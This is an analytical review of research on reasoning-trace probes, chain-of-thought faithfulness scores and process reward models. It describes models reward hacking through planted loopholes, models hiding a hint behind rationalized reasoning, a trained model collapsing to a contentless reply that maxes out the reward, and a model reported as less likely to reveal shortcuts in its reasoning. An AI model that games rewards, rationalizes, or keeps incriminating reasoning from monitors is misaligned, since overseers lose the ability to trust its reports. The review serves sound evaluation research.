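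R1 also seems to have reached some of its GPQA answers early. According to an appendix, the probe and the forced answer were both wrong on 40% of questions at the start, so at least one was right on the other 60%. If both had been guessing, each would have been right 25% of the time, and at least one would have been right on at most 50% of questions.

The rate also depends on the requirement that the text reader reply "N/A" when the text doesn't reveal an answer. Before the trace begins, the reader has no text to use, so it must reply "N/A" even to a question it could easily answer. This requirement is reasonable for testing what the text reveals, but it doesn't show that the probe has access to anything peculiar to R1. A reader allowed to solve the questions would presumably predict most of R1's MMLU answers too, since both models would usually choose the correct option.

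### Written changes of mind

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Let me reconsider". Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or expressed a sudden realization. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. These traces had 2.0 marked steps per 100, compared with 4.5 in the rest. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

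According to the paper's abstract, such changes occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe. The counts show only that they are about half as common when the probe stays confident. Difficulty could also explain the difference, because a hard question may both lower the probe's confidence and produce more second thoughts, even if no particular "Wait" reflects a shift.

Timing is a better test of that link. Boppana and colleagues looked for steps where the probability of the leading option changed by at least 20 percentage points, then checked whether a written change of mind followed within ten steps. For R1 on MMLU, written changes of mind were twice as common after a shift as elsewhere. This didn't hold on GPQA, and with GPT-OSS the written change tended to come before the shift. Results also varied with the window size and threshold, so the researchers concluded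 there was no consistent pattern.

One R1 trace shows why later text can matter even when the probe is confident. The question was what Python 3 would output for a command written in Python 2 syntax. The probe reached 90% confidence in Python 2's answer. At step 38, the model corrected itself to account for the difference between the versions, and the probe's prediction changed with it.

A system that stopped at 90% confidence would have returned the answer R1 went on to reject, but such losses seem to be uncommon. Boppana and colleagues report that stopping when the probe is confident saves up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. In the body of the paper, they report savings of 68% on MMLU at a 95% confidence threshold and 50% on GPQA at an 80% threshold, each keeping 97% of the original performance. For example, an original accuracy of 90% would drop to about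 87%. Because the probe supplies the answer in these tests, they show that the rest of the trace was largely unnecessary for the exam score, but not that the model had stopped considering alternatives.

### What the probe picks up

The probe learns which tokens to emphasize and combines their activations over the whole trace so far. Boppana and colleagues trained it on traces cut at random points and tested it on 528 new MMLU questions:

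| Probe on DeepSeek-R1 | Accuracy, averaged over the trace |
|---|---|
| Attention probe, MMLU | 87.98% |
| Linear probe on a single token, MMLU | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels, MMLU | 28.24% |
| Attention probe trained on MMLU, tested on GPQA | 67.77% |

R1's probe was also well calibrated, meaning its confidence closely matched its accuracy. GPT-OSS's probe transferred less well. On GPQA, it was 50.74% accurate and overconfident. The researchers seem to have chosen the layer and training settings by test accuracy, which inflates the results slightly but can't explain the 56-point gap between the attention and linear probes.

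The transfer to GPQA is good evidence that the probe didn't just learn the quirks of MMLU. Boppana and colleagues use the random-label test to argue that the probe reads an answer that is already there instead of computing one itself, but the test is weaker than they suggest. A probe trained on random labels learns nothing about real answers, so it would score at chance on new questions however much computation it could do.

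A probe may also detect a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next candidate answer mentioned and for the final answer. On a synthetic puzzle, they looked at activations just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong candidate. Their probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time but the final answer only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). A researcher using only a final-answer probe would see its accuracy jump just before the model wrote the answer, and might mistake this for the moment of decision.

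Han and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU, using Qwen3-8B and a probe like the one in *Reasoning Theater*. The final-answer probe beat its baseline by 62.8 points, and the next-mention probe beat its baseline by 23.0. On the 102 questions that Qwen answered wrongly, the final-answer probe predicted Qwen's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was tracking the model's choice, not just detecting the correct option. The two experiments differ in model, task and type of probe, so the researchers can't say what reverses the result.

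To find out whether the model uses what a probe detects, researchers have to change the activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, did this in five small models answering yes-or-no questions. Before any reasoning, their probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, and 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction, where reasoning helped accuracy most. They then shifted the activations in the direction the probe associated with the opposite answer. This flipped answers more often than an equally large shift in an unrelated direction.

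So the direction has some influence on the answer. But the researchers applied the push at every token, including those of the final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly. They also had little success with the one reasoning model they tried.

An answer can still change even if a probe can predict it almost perfectly. On an anachronism-spotting task, Cox and colleagues' probes predicted the models' answers with an AUROC of at least 0.988 before the reasoning began. Yet when the researchers replaced the reasoning with a misleading version, every model changed more than half of its answers. The reasoning text therefore influenced answers that the models could reach without it.

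Probes also need a baseline that uses only the task text. *Why2Speak* (2026) includes one for a model that chooses whether to act or abstain, the closest case here to an agent. The text-only baseline had an AUROC of 0.631. Probes at 25%, 50% and 75% of the reasoning scored 0.64 to 0.68, which was not statistically better, and only the probe at the end reached 0.976. Without the baseline, the early probes might have looked mildly informative. The paper also warns that a probe at the end may be detecting an explanation the model has just written.

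### Truncation TRACE: early success as a sign of cheating

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use forced answers to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward through a loophole without doing the intended task. They assume that a loophole usually takes less effort than the task, so a model that uses one should be able to earn the reward after very little reasoning. They call their score TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). "Truncation TRACE" is a clearer name because an unrelated score of argument structure is also called TRACE.

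Wang and colleagues cut each trace at several points, make the model answer at each cut, and estimate the expected reward. For mathematics they sample five answers per cut, so four rewarded answers give 0.8. For coding they sample one answer and use the share of tests it passes. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) of expected reward against the share of reasoning kept. It is not AUROC, so 0.5 has no special meaning.

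| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward builds up gradually | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Reward comes early | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |

Each quarter of the trace contributes its width times the average reward at its two ends. The first row gives 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.85) = 0.40, and the second gives 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.95 + 1 + 1) = 0.95.

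The researchers trained small models in environments with planted loopholes. In one version of the mathematics task, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the checking program accepted any negative number. In one version of the coding task, the prompt contained the solution with an instruction not to use it. In another, the checking program accepted any program containing the keyword "else". None of the models used tools.

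They labelled a response as a hack if it earned the reward with the loophole but failed without it. For the hints, they tested this by giving the model a wrong hint and checking whether it still succeeded. The detector flagged a response if its score exceeded the model's average score before training. They compared the detector with a judge that read the complete trace and looked for cheating. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B for mathematics and Qwen2.5-32B for code.

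Wang and colleagues measured detection by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged responses that are hacks and the share of hacks that the detector flags. They report gains over the judge of more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in coding. Some of these tests took the hacks from one model and the honest responses from another, so a detector could succeed by telling the models apart. Tests on a single model avoid this problem. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the disguised answers, truncation TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0, while the judge reached about 0.7.

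In the corresponding coding test, the early-answer method had an F1 of 0.6 and the judge had an F1 below 0.1. The judge evidently missed nearly all the hacks, but 0.6 isn't necessarily good. If 43% of the responses were hacks, flagging every response would also give an F1 of 0.6.

Wang and colleagues also claim that their score can reveal unknown loopholes. They sorted responses into two groups by score and asked another language model what distinguished the groups, and it identified the disguised answers. However, they told that model in the prompt, which is printed in the appendix, that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the loophole was hardly unknown. The grouping may still have helped, since groups based on the judge's labels didn't lead to the same finding.

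Methods that don't rely on the model disclosing shortcuts in its chain of thought could become more useful. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. A score based on that text could therefore be high because the model omitted evidence of a shortcut.

### A baseline for difficulty

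A high truncation TRACE score shows only that the model could earn the reward early. It might have copied a leaked answer, remembered the question from training or solved an easy problem without writing out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits tasks that need extended reasoning, and that multiple-choice questions are a problem because models can guess. Their measure would make much of R1's work on MMLU look like cheating.

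Their threshold accounts for difficulty only on average. Suppose it is 0.60, and a trained model scores 0.95 on two problems. Before training, it scored 0.90 on one and 0.40 on the other. The detector flags both responses, though the first is hardly surprising. Subtracting each problem's earlier score gives 0.05 and 0.55, which separates them. But training can also make a model better at a problem, so even a gain of 0.55 needs a further test:

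| Possible cause | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answer in the prompt | Replace it with a wrong one | The model gives the wrong answer |
| Memory of the question | Change the facts but keep the difficulty | Early answers fail |
| Problem easy for this model | Change the facts but keep the difficulty | Early answers still succeed |

Wang and colleagues use the wrong-hint test to label their data, but outside an experiment nobody knows where the leak is. As with MemoReason, it is hard to keep the difficulty equal in the tests that change the facts.

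Models trained without a loophole kept roughly the same score throughout training, and with a different training algorithm the score fell. This is some evidence that ordinary improvement does not raise the score. The method could still raise false alarms if training made a model continue writing after it had found the answer. The researchers propose correcting for this by comparing the model's scores before and after training on problems known to have no loophole. They also note that the threshold would be too high if the starting model already exploited hints.

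Another approach is to discard problems that need no reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, dropped every trace where the model could answer correctly straight away, then made the model answer after each sentence of the remaining traces. In mathematics, logic and science, the three models they tested still settled on their final answers around the middle of the trace on average. Confidence often rose sharply after a single sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics traces, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest.

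The filter removes the simplest cases of recall and easy questions, so early settling also happens outside those cases. The timing depended more on the model than on problem difficulty. Gemma-4-26B often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. A raw early-answer score would therefore make Gemma's reasoning look less genuine, though Gemma may just write more after finding the answer.

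Scalena and colleagues call the steps after that point epiphenomenal, meaning they have little or no effect on the answer. They tested this by changing numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's traces. When they changed half of the numbers after the model had settled, the answer stayed the same in 72% of cases. When they changed half of the numbers before that point and removed the later text, it stayed the same in only 27%. The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison favours this result, because the model could still see the intact early reasoning when the later numbers were wrong. The later text also had some effect, since changing it altered 28% of answers. It may also contain checks that would have changed the answer if they had found a mistake.

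The assumption that cheating takes less effort than honest work is less likely to hold for agents. Suppose a coding agent spends thirty steps searching for a hidden file of test answers and then copies one. If researchers cut its trajectory at step 20 and made it submit a solution, it would get no reward, so truncation TRACE would give the run a low score and classify it as honest. An honest agent that recognized a familiar bug and fixed it in the second step would score much higher.

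## Faithfulness scores compared with human labels

To test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning before it, researchers change the reasoning and measure how much the answer changes. They cut the trace short, delete single steps, insert mistakes, reword the text or replace it with dots. They call the results faithfulness scores. Faithfulness here means that the written reasoning reflects what produced the answer, whereas the Filtered Reasoning Score rates whether the reasoning is internally consistent.

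*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) compared one of these scores with human labels. Traces that people had labeled unfaithful usually scored higher than those labeled faithful. Like the other studies in this section, this one used models answering single questions, not agents.

### How the scores work

Most of the tests go back to work by Lanham and colleagues in 2023. As Zaman and Srivastava explain in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), there are four common versions:

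| Test | Change to the trace | What should happen if the trace is faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | Cut it off before the end | The answer changes |
| Adding Mistakes | Insert an error and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler Tokens | Replace it with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword it without changing the meaning | The answer stays the same |

The score that Angdembay and colleagues tested, called soft faithfulness, removes one step at a time. If the model gave the answer a* after T steps, then

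soft faithfulness = (1/T) × Σ |P(a* | whole trace) − P(a* | trace without step i)|

Suppose three pens cost £2, and two models say that 12 pens cost £8. Both write the same three steps, but one can do the sum and the other got the answer from a hint and wrote the steps to justify it. The table shows how probable each model finds "£8" after a deletion:

| Step removed | Model that can do the sum | Model that had a hint |
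|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| "12 pens make 4 groups of 3" | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| "Each group costs £2" | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| "4 × 2 = 8" | 0.85 | 0.35 |

The changes for the first model are 0.02, 0 and 0.10, so it scores 0.12 / 3 = 0.04. The second scores (0.35 + 0.25 + 0.60) / 3 = 0.40. The rationalization therefore gets a faithfulness score ten times that of the real calculation. These numbers are invented, but Angdembay and colleagues think something like this happens in real traces.

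### Who labelled the traces

The human labels come from *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which collected over 1,000 traces from Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 378 questions about logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. Two experts in language-model reasoning judged whether each trace reflected the model's internal reasoning. Under the instructions they were given, a trace could be faithful even if it contained errors.

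The experts first worked separately, then discussed doubtful cases and disagreements, refined their categories, and rechecked each other's labels until they agreed. They discarded the cases they couldn't settle. The final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the subject. This procedure almost guaranteed high agreement, so these figures don't show how often two people would reach the same verdict independently.

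The experts looked for two kinds of unfaithfulness. In post-hoc reasoning, the model has its answer first and then builds a case for it. In a spurious chain, the steps contain gaps or contradictions, or have little to do with the answer. The most common fault was a skipped step, found in about a quarter of unfaithful cases. But a model may carry out a step internally without writing it down, so a gap in the text is weak evidence about what produced the answer.

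Some of the experts' published reasons for their labels are hard to follow. One question was what "coma" originally stood for. The model wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep and so never stood for a phrase, and it chose the correct option. The experts labelled this trace unfaithful for "overturning previous reasoning without giving any explanation", although it doesn't seem to contradict itself. For another trace, the stated reason was "Seems to be using post-hoc reasoning".

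### Unfaithful traces usually score higher

The published data include soft faithfulness scores for the two open models, Llama and Qwen. Angdembay and colleagues compared these scores with the human labels on 633 traces and found an AUROC of 0.349, with a 95% interval of 0.305 to 0.389. Random guessing would give 0.5, so the score was worse than chance at identifying unfaithful reasoning.

The result looks different when right and wrong answers are separated:

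| Answer | Mean score, labelled faithful | Mean score, labelled unfaithful | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.230 | 0.405 | 0.333 |
| Wrong | 0.371 | 0.397 | 0.470 |

Right answers with faithful reasoning have the lowest mean score, and the other three means are close together. On wrong answers, the score doesn't separate the two groups, since the interval around 0.470 includes 0.5.

The overall AUROC of 0.349 also depends on how often each combination of correctness and faithfulness label occurs. By the published counts, nearly half of the pairs behind it compare a right, faithful trace with a wrong, unfaithful one, and the AUROC for those pairs alone is 0.300. Part of the reversal therefore arises because right answers tend to get lower scores and are also more likely to be labeled "faithful". But this can't explain the AUROC of 0.333 among right answers.

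The size of the effect is uncertain. Only 74 of the traces with correct answers were labeled "unfaithful", and the overall AUROC was 0.43 for one model and 0.29 for the other. On biomedical questions, with about 40 traces per model, the AUROC was near chance.

Shen and colleagues had already tested eleven ways of detecting unfaithful traces, but their main results reported F1, which can hide a reversal. Their test that removed steps beat random labels in 11 of 16 combinations of model and subject. But flagging all 633 traces would give an F1 of 0.52, and flagging a random half would give about 0.41, so the test may have beaten random labels just by flagging more traces.

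Whether the answer was wrong predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.696, better than any of the automatic scores. Only a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, did better. It was given the trace but not the correct answer, and it reached 0.782 on the full set of labelled traces, with 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones. But its prompt described much the same faults that the experts had looked for, and it was given the same text. Its success shows that another reader can recognize the faults, but it doesn't show that they reveal the model's internal process.

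The labels have also changed since Shen and colleagues wrote their paper, even though agreement between the experts was high. In the paper, 185 of 1,183 traces had a right answer and unfaithful reasoning, compared with 107 of 1,303 in the later release. The share of unfaithful traces that had wrong answers rose from 52% to 69%. Angdembay and colleagues couldn't recover the earlier labels, so they don't know whether those would have given the same AUROC.

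### Why a genuine solution can get a low score

Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that solved the problem can work out a missing step again, so deleting the step barely affects its answer. A model that is rationalizing reached its answer for some other reason and can't reconstruct a route to it without the supporting text. On this view, soft faithfulness measures how strongly the answer depends on the text, and that dependence may be weak even when the model genuinely solved the problem.

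This fits the low mean for faithful traces with right answers. The researchers also looked for the same pattern without human labels. They put mathematics questions to Llama and Qwen. When a model got one wrong, they asked it again with a comment such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure", where B was correct. They kept the new trace if the model switched to B without mentioning the comment, and compared these traces with traces in which the model was right without help.

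On the multiple-choice questions, the AUROC was 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. Rewording the hint gave almost the same values. The reversal therefore doesn't depend entirely on what annotators find convincing.

However, the unaided traces all come from questions the model had just solved, and the hinted ones from questions it had just got wrong. A model will usually find it easier to fill gaps in the first group. Angdembay and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the result as support for their explanation, not as independent evidence that the score is inversely related to faithfulness. The two groups overlapped somewhat in difficulty, since Llama solved 59% of the hinted questions on another attempt without the hint.

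The hint may cause another problem. According to an appendix, the researchers calculate the score from the question, the options and the reasoning. If they left out the hint here too, the trace was the only text pointing the model towards B, so deleting parts of it would naturally affect the answer. A better comparison would use questions that the model is equally likely to get right with no written reasoning. If the explanation is correct, most of the reversal should disappear in that comparison.

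The low score could also be correct for the solved problems. If the model gives the same answer without a step, its answer doesn't depend on that step. A reader might label the text faithful even if it is performative in Boppana and colleagues' sense, and the human label would then be wrong.

That defence doesn't work for the hinted traces, where the model switched to the answer because of the hint and the text conceals this. The answer may still depend on the text once the hint is gone, so a high score can be an accurate measure of dependence. But it doesn't help an auditor catch rationalizations, which is one of the main reasons for measuring faithfulness.

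Angdembay and colleagues report that Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness metrics don't measure faithfulness*, also found AUROCs below chance for related scores. Gur-Arieh and colleagues constructed their own ground truth instead of using human labels, which makes the reversal harder to attribute to the annotators.

### Changing what the model believes

Zaman and Srivastava also avoid human labels by giving two copies of a model different false facts. One copy learns that Rihanna is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation "She is a researcher" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

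A good score should rate the matching explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava measured how often each score does this, so random guessing would get 0.5. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on fact checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that need several facts. The table summarizes the eight results for each score. CC-SHAP checks whether the words in the question that influenced the answer also influenced the explanation. The other scores damage the trace, but CC-SHAP doesn't.

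| Score | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.286 | 0.460 | 0.752 |
| Filler Tokens | 0.266 | 0.487 | 0.824 |
| Adding Mistakes | 0.405 | 0.508 | 0.599 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.509 | 0.554 | 0.609 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.318 | 0.561 | 0.939 |

Paraphrasing was the most dependable score, but it was significantly above 0.5 in only five of the eight tests. On fact checking, Filler Tokens scored 0.824 with Qwen but 0.280 with Gemma, so evidence that it works on one model is little reason to trust it on another. On questions that needed several facts, no score did significantly better than guessing.

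An advantage of this criterion is that the researchers know which fact they changed, but it fails if the edit doesn't work. They therefore tested whether each edited model predicted the matching explanation better than the other one. It nearly always did for fact checking, but less than half the time for analogies. Both of CC-SHAP's extreme values come from the analogies, so they may reflect failed edits more than the quality of the score.

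Scores that only classify an explanation as faithful or unfaithful did far worse, often getting close to 0. But the test counts a tie as a failure, and a yes-or-no score will often give both explanations the same value. A result near 0 can therefore come from ties rather than from rating the wrong explanation higher, so 0.5 isn't a fair baseline for these scores. Finer scales do seem more useful, but the gap in results exaggerates their advantage.

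In the main tests, the researchers also wrote the explanations, because the models' own explanations often left out the changed fact. This makes the comparison cleaner but less like ordinary use, where the model writes its own reasoning and the cause of the answer may be something nobody thought to change.

### FaithMATE: training on one score and testing the others

If several scores measure the same property, a model trained to improve on one should improve on the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) test this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework they call FaithMATE. They sample several traces for each question and pick the ones with the highest and lowest scores. One training method teaches the model to imitate the highest-scoring trace, and another also teaches it to avoid the lowest-scoring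 one.

The study used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, two sets of multiple-choice questions and six scores. Five of the scores are in the table above. The sixth is the fraction of reasoning steps for which the model's answer changes after it is made to unlearn the knowledge behind that step. If the answer changes for one step out of four, the score is 0.25.

Training on one of the four tests that damage the trace raised the score on another in 96 of 144 cases, compared with about 72 expected if the tests were unrelated. This suggests that the tests overlap but aren't interchangeable. Training on Adding Mistakes lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, perhaps because Adding Mistakes rewards answers that change easily, while Paraphrasing rewards stable ones.

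Training on the unlearning score gave more consistent results, raising the other scores in 47 of 55 cases. Sun and colleagues conclude that the unlearning score is the more reliable training target, but they can't easily apply it to mathematics or code. Making a model unlearn a number or an operator in one step may damage the model's use of it elsewhere.

Several scores can rise together without the reasoning becoming more faithful. Most of the scores measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, and that probability can fall further when the model starts out more confident. Accuracy also rose by six to eight points on average on one set of questions. It barely changed on the other set, where gains on one score still carried over to others, so better accuracy can't fully explain the gains. Greater confidence might, and comparing traces with the same starting probability would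 help rule that out.

Sun and colleagues also combined models by adding together the changes that training had made to their parameters. Combining the Llama models trained on Early Answering and Filler Tokens raised the Early Answering score from 0.121 to 0.376, but the Paraphrasing score, which should be as close to 0 as possible, moved from −0.022 to −0.040. Reporting only the Early Answering score would have made this look like a large improvement in faithfulness.

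FaithMATE uses the other scores as its criterion, so it measures agreement, not validity, as Sun and colleagues say. If several of these tests give genuine solutions low marks because the model can reconstruct missing text, the tests could agree with one another and share the same error.

### What annotators can and can't judge

Sun and colleagues chose not to ask people to rate faithfulness. They argue that people can't observe how billions of parameters produce an answer, so asking them whether a trace matches that process may be flawed. Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes this work, distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable an explanation seems to people. A persuasive explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

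The labels in FaithCoT-Bench could therefore be ratings of plausibility. Shen and colleagues accept that the internal reasoning is unobservable, so they use visible signs instead and leave checking those signs against the model's internal activity to future work. The experts may also have been influenced by whether the answer was right, despite their instructions, which would help explain why so many unfaithful labels fall on wrong answers.

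Some evidence suggests that the labels capture more than style. Angdembay and colleagues trained probes to recognize the hinted traces from a model's activations, without using human labels. In Llama, these probes also predicted the experts' labels on wrong answers, with an average AUROC of 0.616 across layers. Probes given only the question did not predict the labels, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. The effect is small, and probes trained the same way on Qwen did no better than chance, but the Llama result links the experts' labels to traces in which a hint had changed the answer.

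The criteria don't have to agree, because they measure different properties. The experts judged whether a trace reads like how the model actually reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether an explanation names the fact that the model was given. Deleting a step tests whether the answer depends on that text. A model that has memorized 7 × 8 could write an accurate derivation that satisfies a reader, yet rarely change its answer when a step is deleted. Calling all of these properties "faithfulness" makes a difference in definition look like a measurement error.

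Deleting a step could affect agents differently, because an agent's trajectory contains information that the model can't work out again, such as the contents of a file or the result of a test. Deleting such a step could change an honest agent's answer considerably, so the score might not penalize honest work the way it seems to on exam questions. But an agent that copied a leaked answer from a file would depend just as much on the step containing that answer.

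## What happens when a reasoning score is used as a training reward

Researchers tested most of these scores on models that had not been trained to raise them. But developers can also use a score as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Over training, the model's text can become quite different from the text used to validate the score, so a score validated for comparing models can fail as a reward.

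A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a score M is the average of two properties of a solution, the quality of its reasoning (Q) and the polish of its style (S). Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In ordinary solutions they correlate at 0.8, because models that reason well also tend to write well. Then:

variance of M = (1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) / 4 = 0.9

covariance of M and Q = (1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9

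correlation of M and Q = 0.9 / √0.9 ≈ 0.95

That is higher than the 0.92 Sakib and colleagues reported between their judge and human experts. In the validation data, solutions that score 1 also average 1 in quality, so the score looks almost ideal.

Now suppose a developer trains a model to raise M. Style may be easier to change than reasoning, so suppose training raises S by two standard deviations without changing Q. M rises by 1, or about 1.05 of its standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, an average solution moves to about the 85th percentile, although its reasoning is no better.

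The same score would still be useful for picking the best of several ordinary solutions. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, find a similar difference between selection and training in the research they survey. When researchers selected among GPT-4's solutions to MATH problems, a process reward model, which scores each step, picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, and a model that scored whole solutions did so 72.4% of the time. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of scoring each step is much less clear, and rewarding only the outcome sometimes works better. Liu and colleagues also warn that a reward model's accuracy at telling good solutions from bad ones may not predict how well it works in training.

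To expose the problem in the example, researchers would have to change a solution's style while keeping its reasoning the same. Collecting more ratings of ordinary solutions wouldn't expose it, because M correlates with style at 0.95 too.

### Process reward models under optimization

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran this kind of test on two process reward models with 7 billion parameters, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. They started with solutions from ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions in which people have marked the errors. GPT-4o then altered each solution or its question. Four kinds of alteration kept the meaning and four damaged the logic. The table gives the average change in reward, on a scale from 0 to 1:

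| Alteration | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Attach a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

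Style changes hardly affected either model. People inspected only the pairs whose reward changed by more than 0.5, and dropped the faulty ones. This may make the models look slightly steadier than they are, but the average changes are so small that it probably matters little.

Both models were uneven at detecting damaged logic. Qwen's score changed sharply when the question gave a distance of 8 miles and the solution used 3, but barely changed when there was no question. It is less clear which model better detects a mismatched question. According to the paper's text, Skywork penalizes the mismatch heavily and Qwen largely misses it, but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen.

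Some of the weak reactions are defensible. In the paper's example of an unfounded assumption, the altered step assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before. Skywork estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer, and an assumption that the calculation doesn't use doesn't necessarily lower that chance.

This evidence might give a developer reason to worry about logic, but little reason to worry about style. Tiwari and colleagues then trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME 2024 competition problems, with a process reward model's score as the only reward. One run used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork, and the other used the Qwen reward model.

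The paper's abstract combines the two runs when it reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%. With Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With Qwen, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to 0%.

By the end of the second run, the model gave the same reply to every problem: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The reward model correctly scored this sentence as free of errors. The flaw was that Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the reward. A real attempt at a solution whose steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 gets a reward of 0.3, while a single sentence with no errors gets 1.0.

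Adding up the step scores would create a different loophole. The honest attempt would earn 2.0, and adding five trivial steps that score 1.0 each would raise this to 7.0. Liu and colleagues describe models that learned to pad their solutions with correct but unnecessary steps. They list a method based on the lowest step score as a remedy, but that method also includes a small reward for verified answers, which the contentless reply would not earn.

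### How much of the gain was style

To find out what the model had learned in the Skywork run, Tiwari and colleagues gave it problems from AIME 2025 and reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. If better reasoning had produced the higher rewards, rewording should have made no difference.

| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
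| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training raised the reward by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 (43%) of that gain. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the lost portion to style. They don't report rewording the untrained model's solutions, so some of the drop may come from the rewording itself. In the earlier test, rewording lowered the larger Skywork model's score by 0.02 on average. Subtracting that here would reduce the share to about 38%, which doesn't change the conclusion.

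The paper calls the other 57% the content component because it survived the rewording. But the trained model still solved almost none of the AIME 2024 problems, so this component can't all be better reasoning either. Tiwari and colleagues describe the model's solutions as elaborate but flawed. A reward model might well score an elaborate derivation as progress even when it is flawed, and rewording wouldn't remove that error.

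Rewording had a far larger effect here than in the first test, which used ordinary solutions. GPT-4o's rewrites cover normal differences in wording and were not chosen for their effect on the reward. Training, however, reinforces any wording the reward model scores more highly, even if it is unusual. A style test on ordinary text is therefore a poor way to predict which wording training will reinforce.

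Tiwari and colleagues also searched for inputs that would raise the reward of flawed solutions. The search worked very well against the smallest model, had a modest effect on the larger Skywork model, and failed against Qwen. Yet Qwen was the reward model that the training run defeated completely, so resistance to a direct attack didn't predict resistance to ordinary training.

The paper concludes that current process reward models detect fluency and don't verify reasoning. That overstates the results, because fluency can't explain Qwen's sharp reaction to changed numbers. The training test was also hard, since the small model solved almost no AIME problems to begin with and so had few correct solutions to learn from. A reward for correct answers might have achieved little as well, but the paper reports no such comparison. The runs do show that the reward can rise almost to its maximum without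 any improvement in accuracy, but a model that could already solve half the problems might have learned more from the same reward.

### Toulmin TRACE: scoring the structure of an argument

Kim and Yang (2026) report a more encouraging result in *TRACE*. Their score, Toulmin TRACE, shares only its name with truncation TRACE. It is based on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of how arguments are built, with two additions from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people monitor their own thinking.

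A small classifier gives each sentence of a chain of thought any of eight labels that apply:

| Label | What the sentence does |
|---|---|
| Claim | States a conclusion |
| Evidence | Gives a fact or observation |
| Warrant | Links evidence to a claim |
| Backing | Supports that link, for example with a theorem |
| Qualifier | Expresses certainty or doubt |
| Rebuttal | Raises an objection or alternative |
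| Monitoring | Checks progress or notices an error |
| Evaluation | Judges whether the reasoning is right |

The score has two parts:

score = 0.7 × state validity + 0.3 × transition coherence

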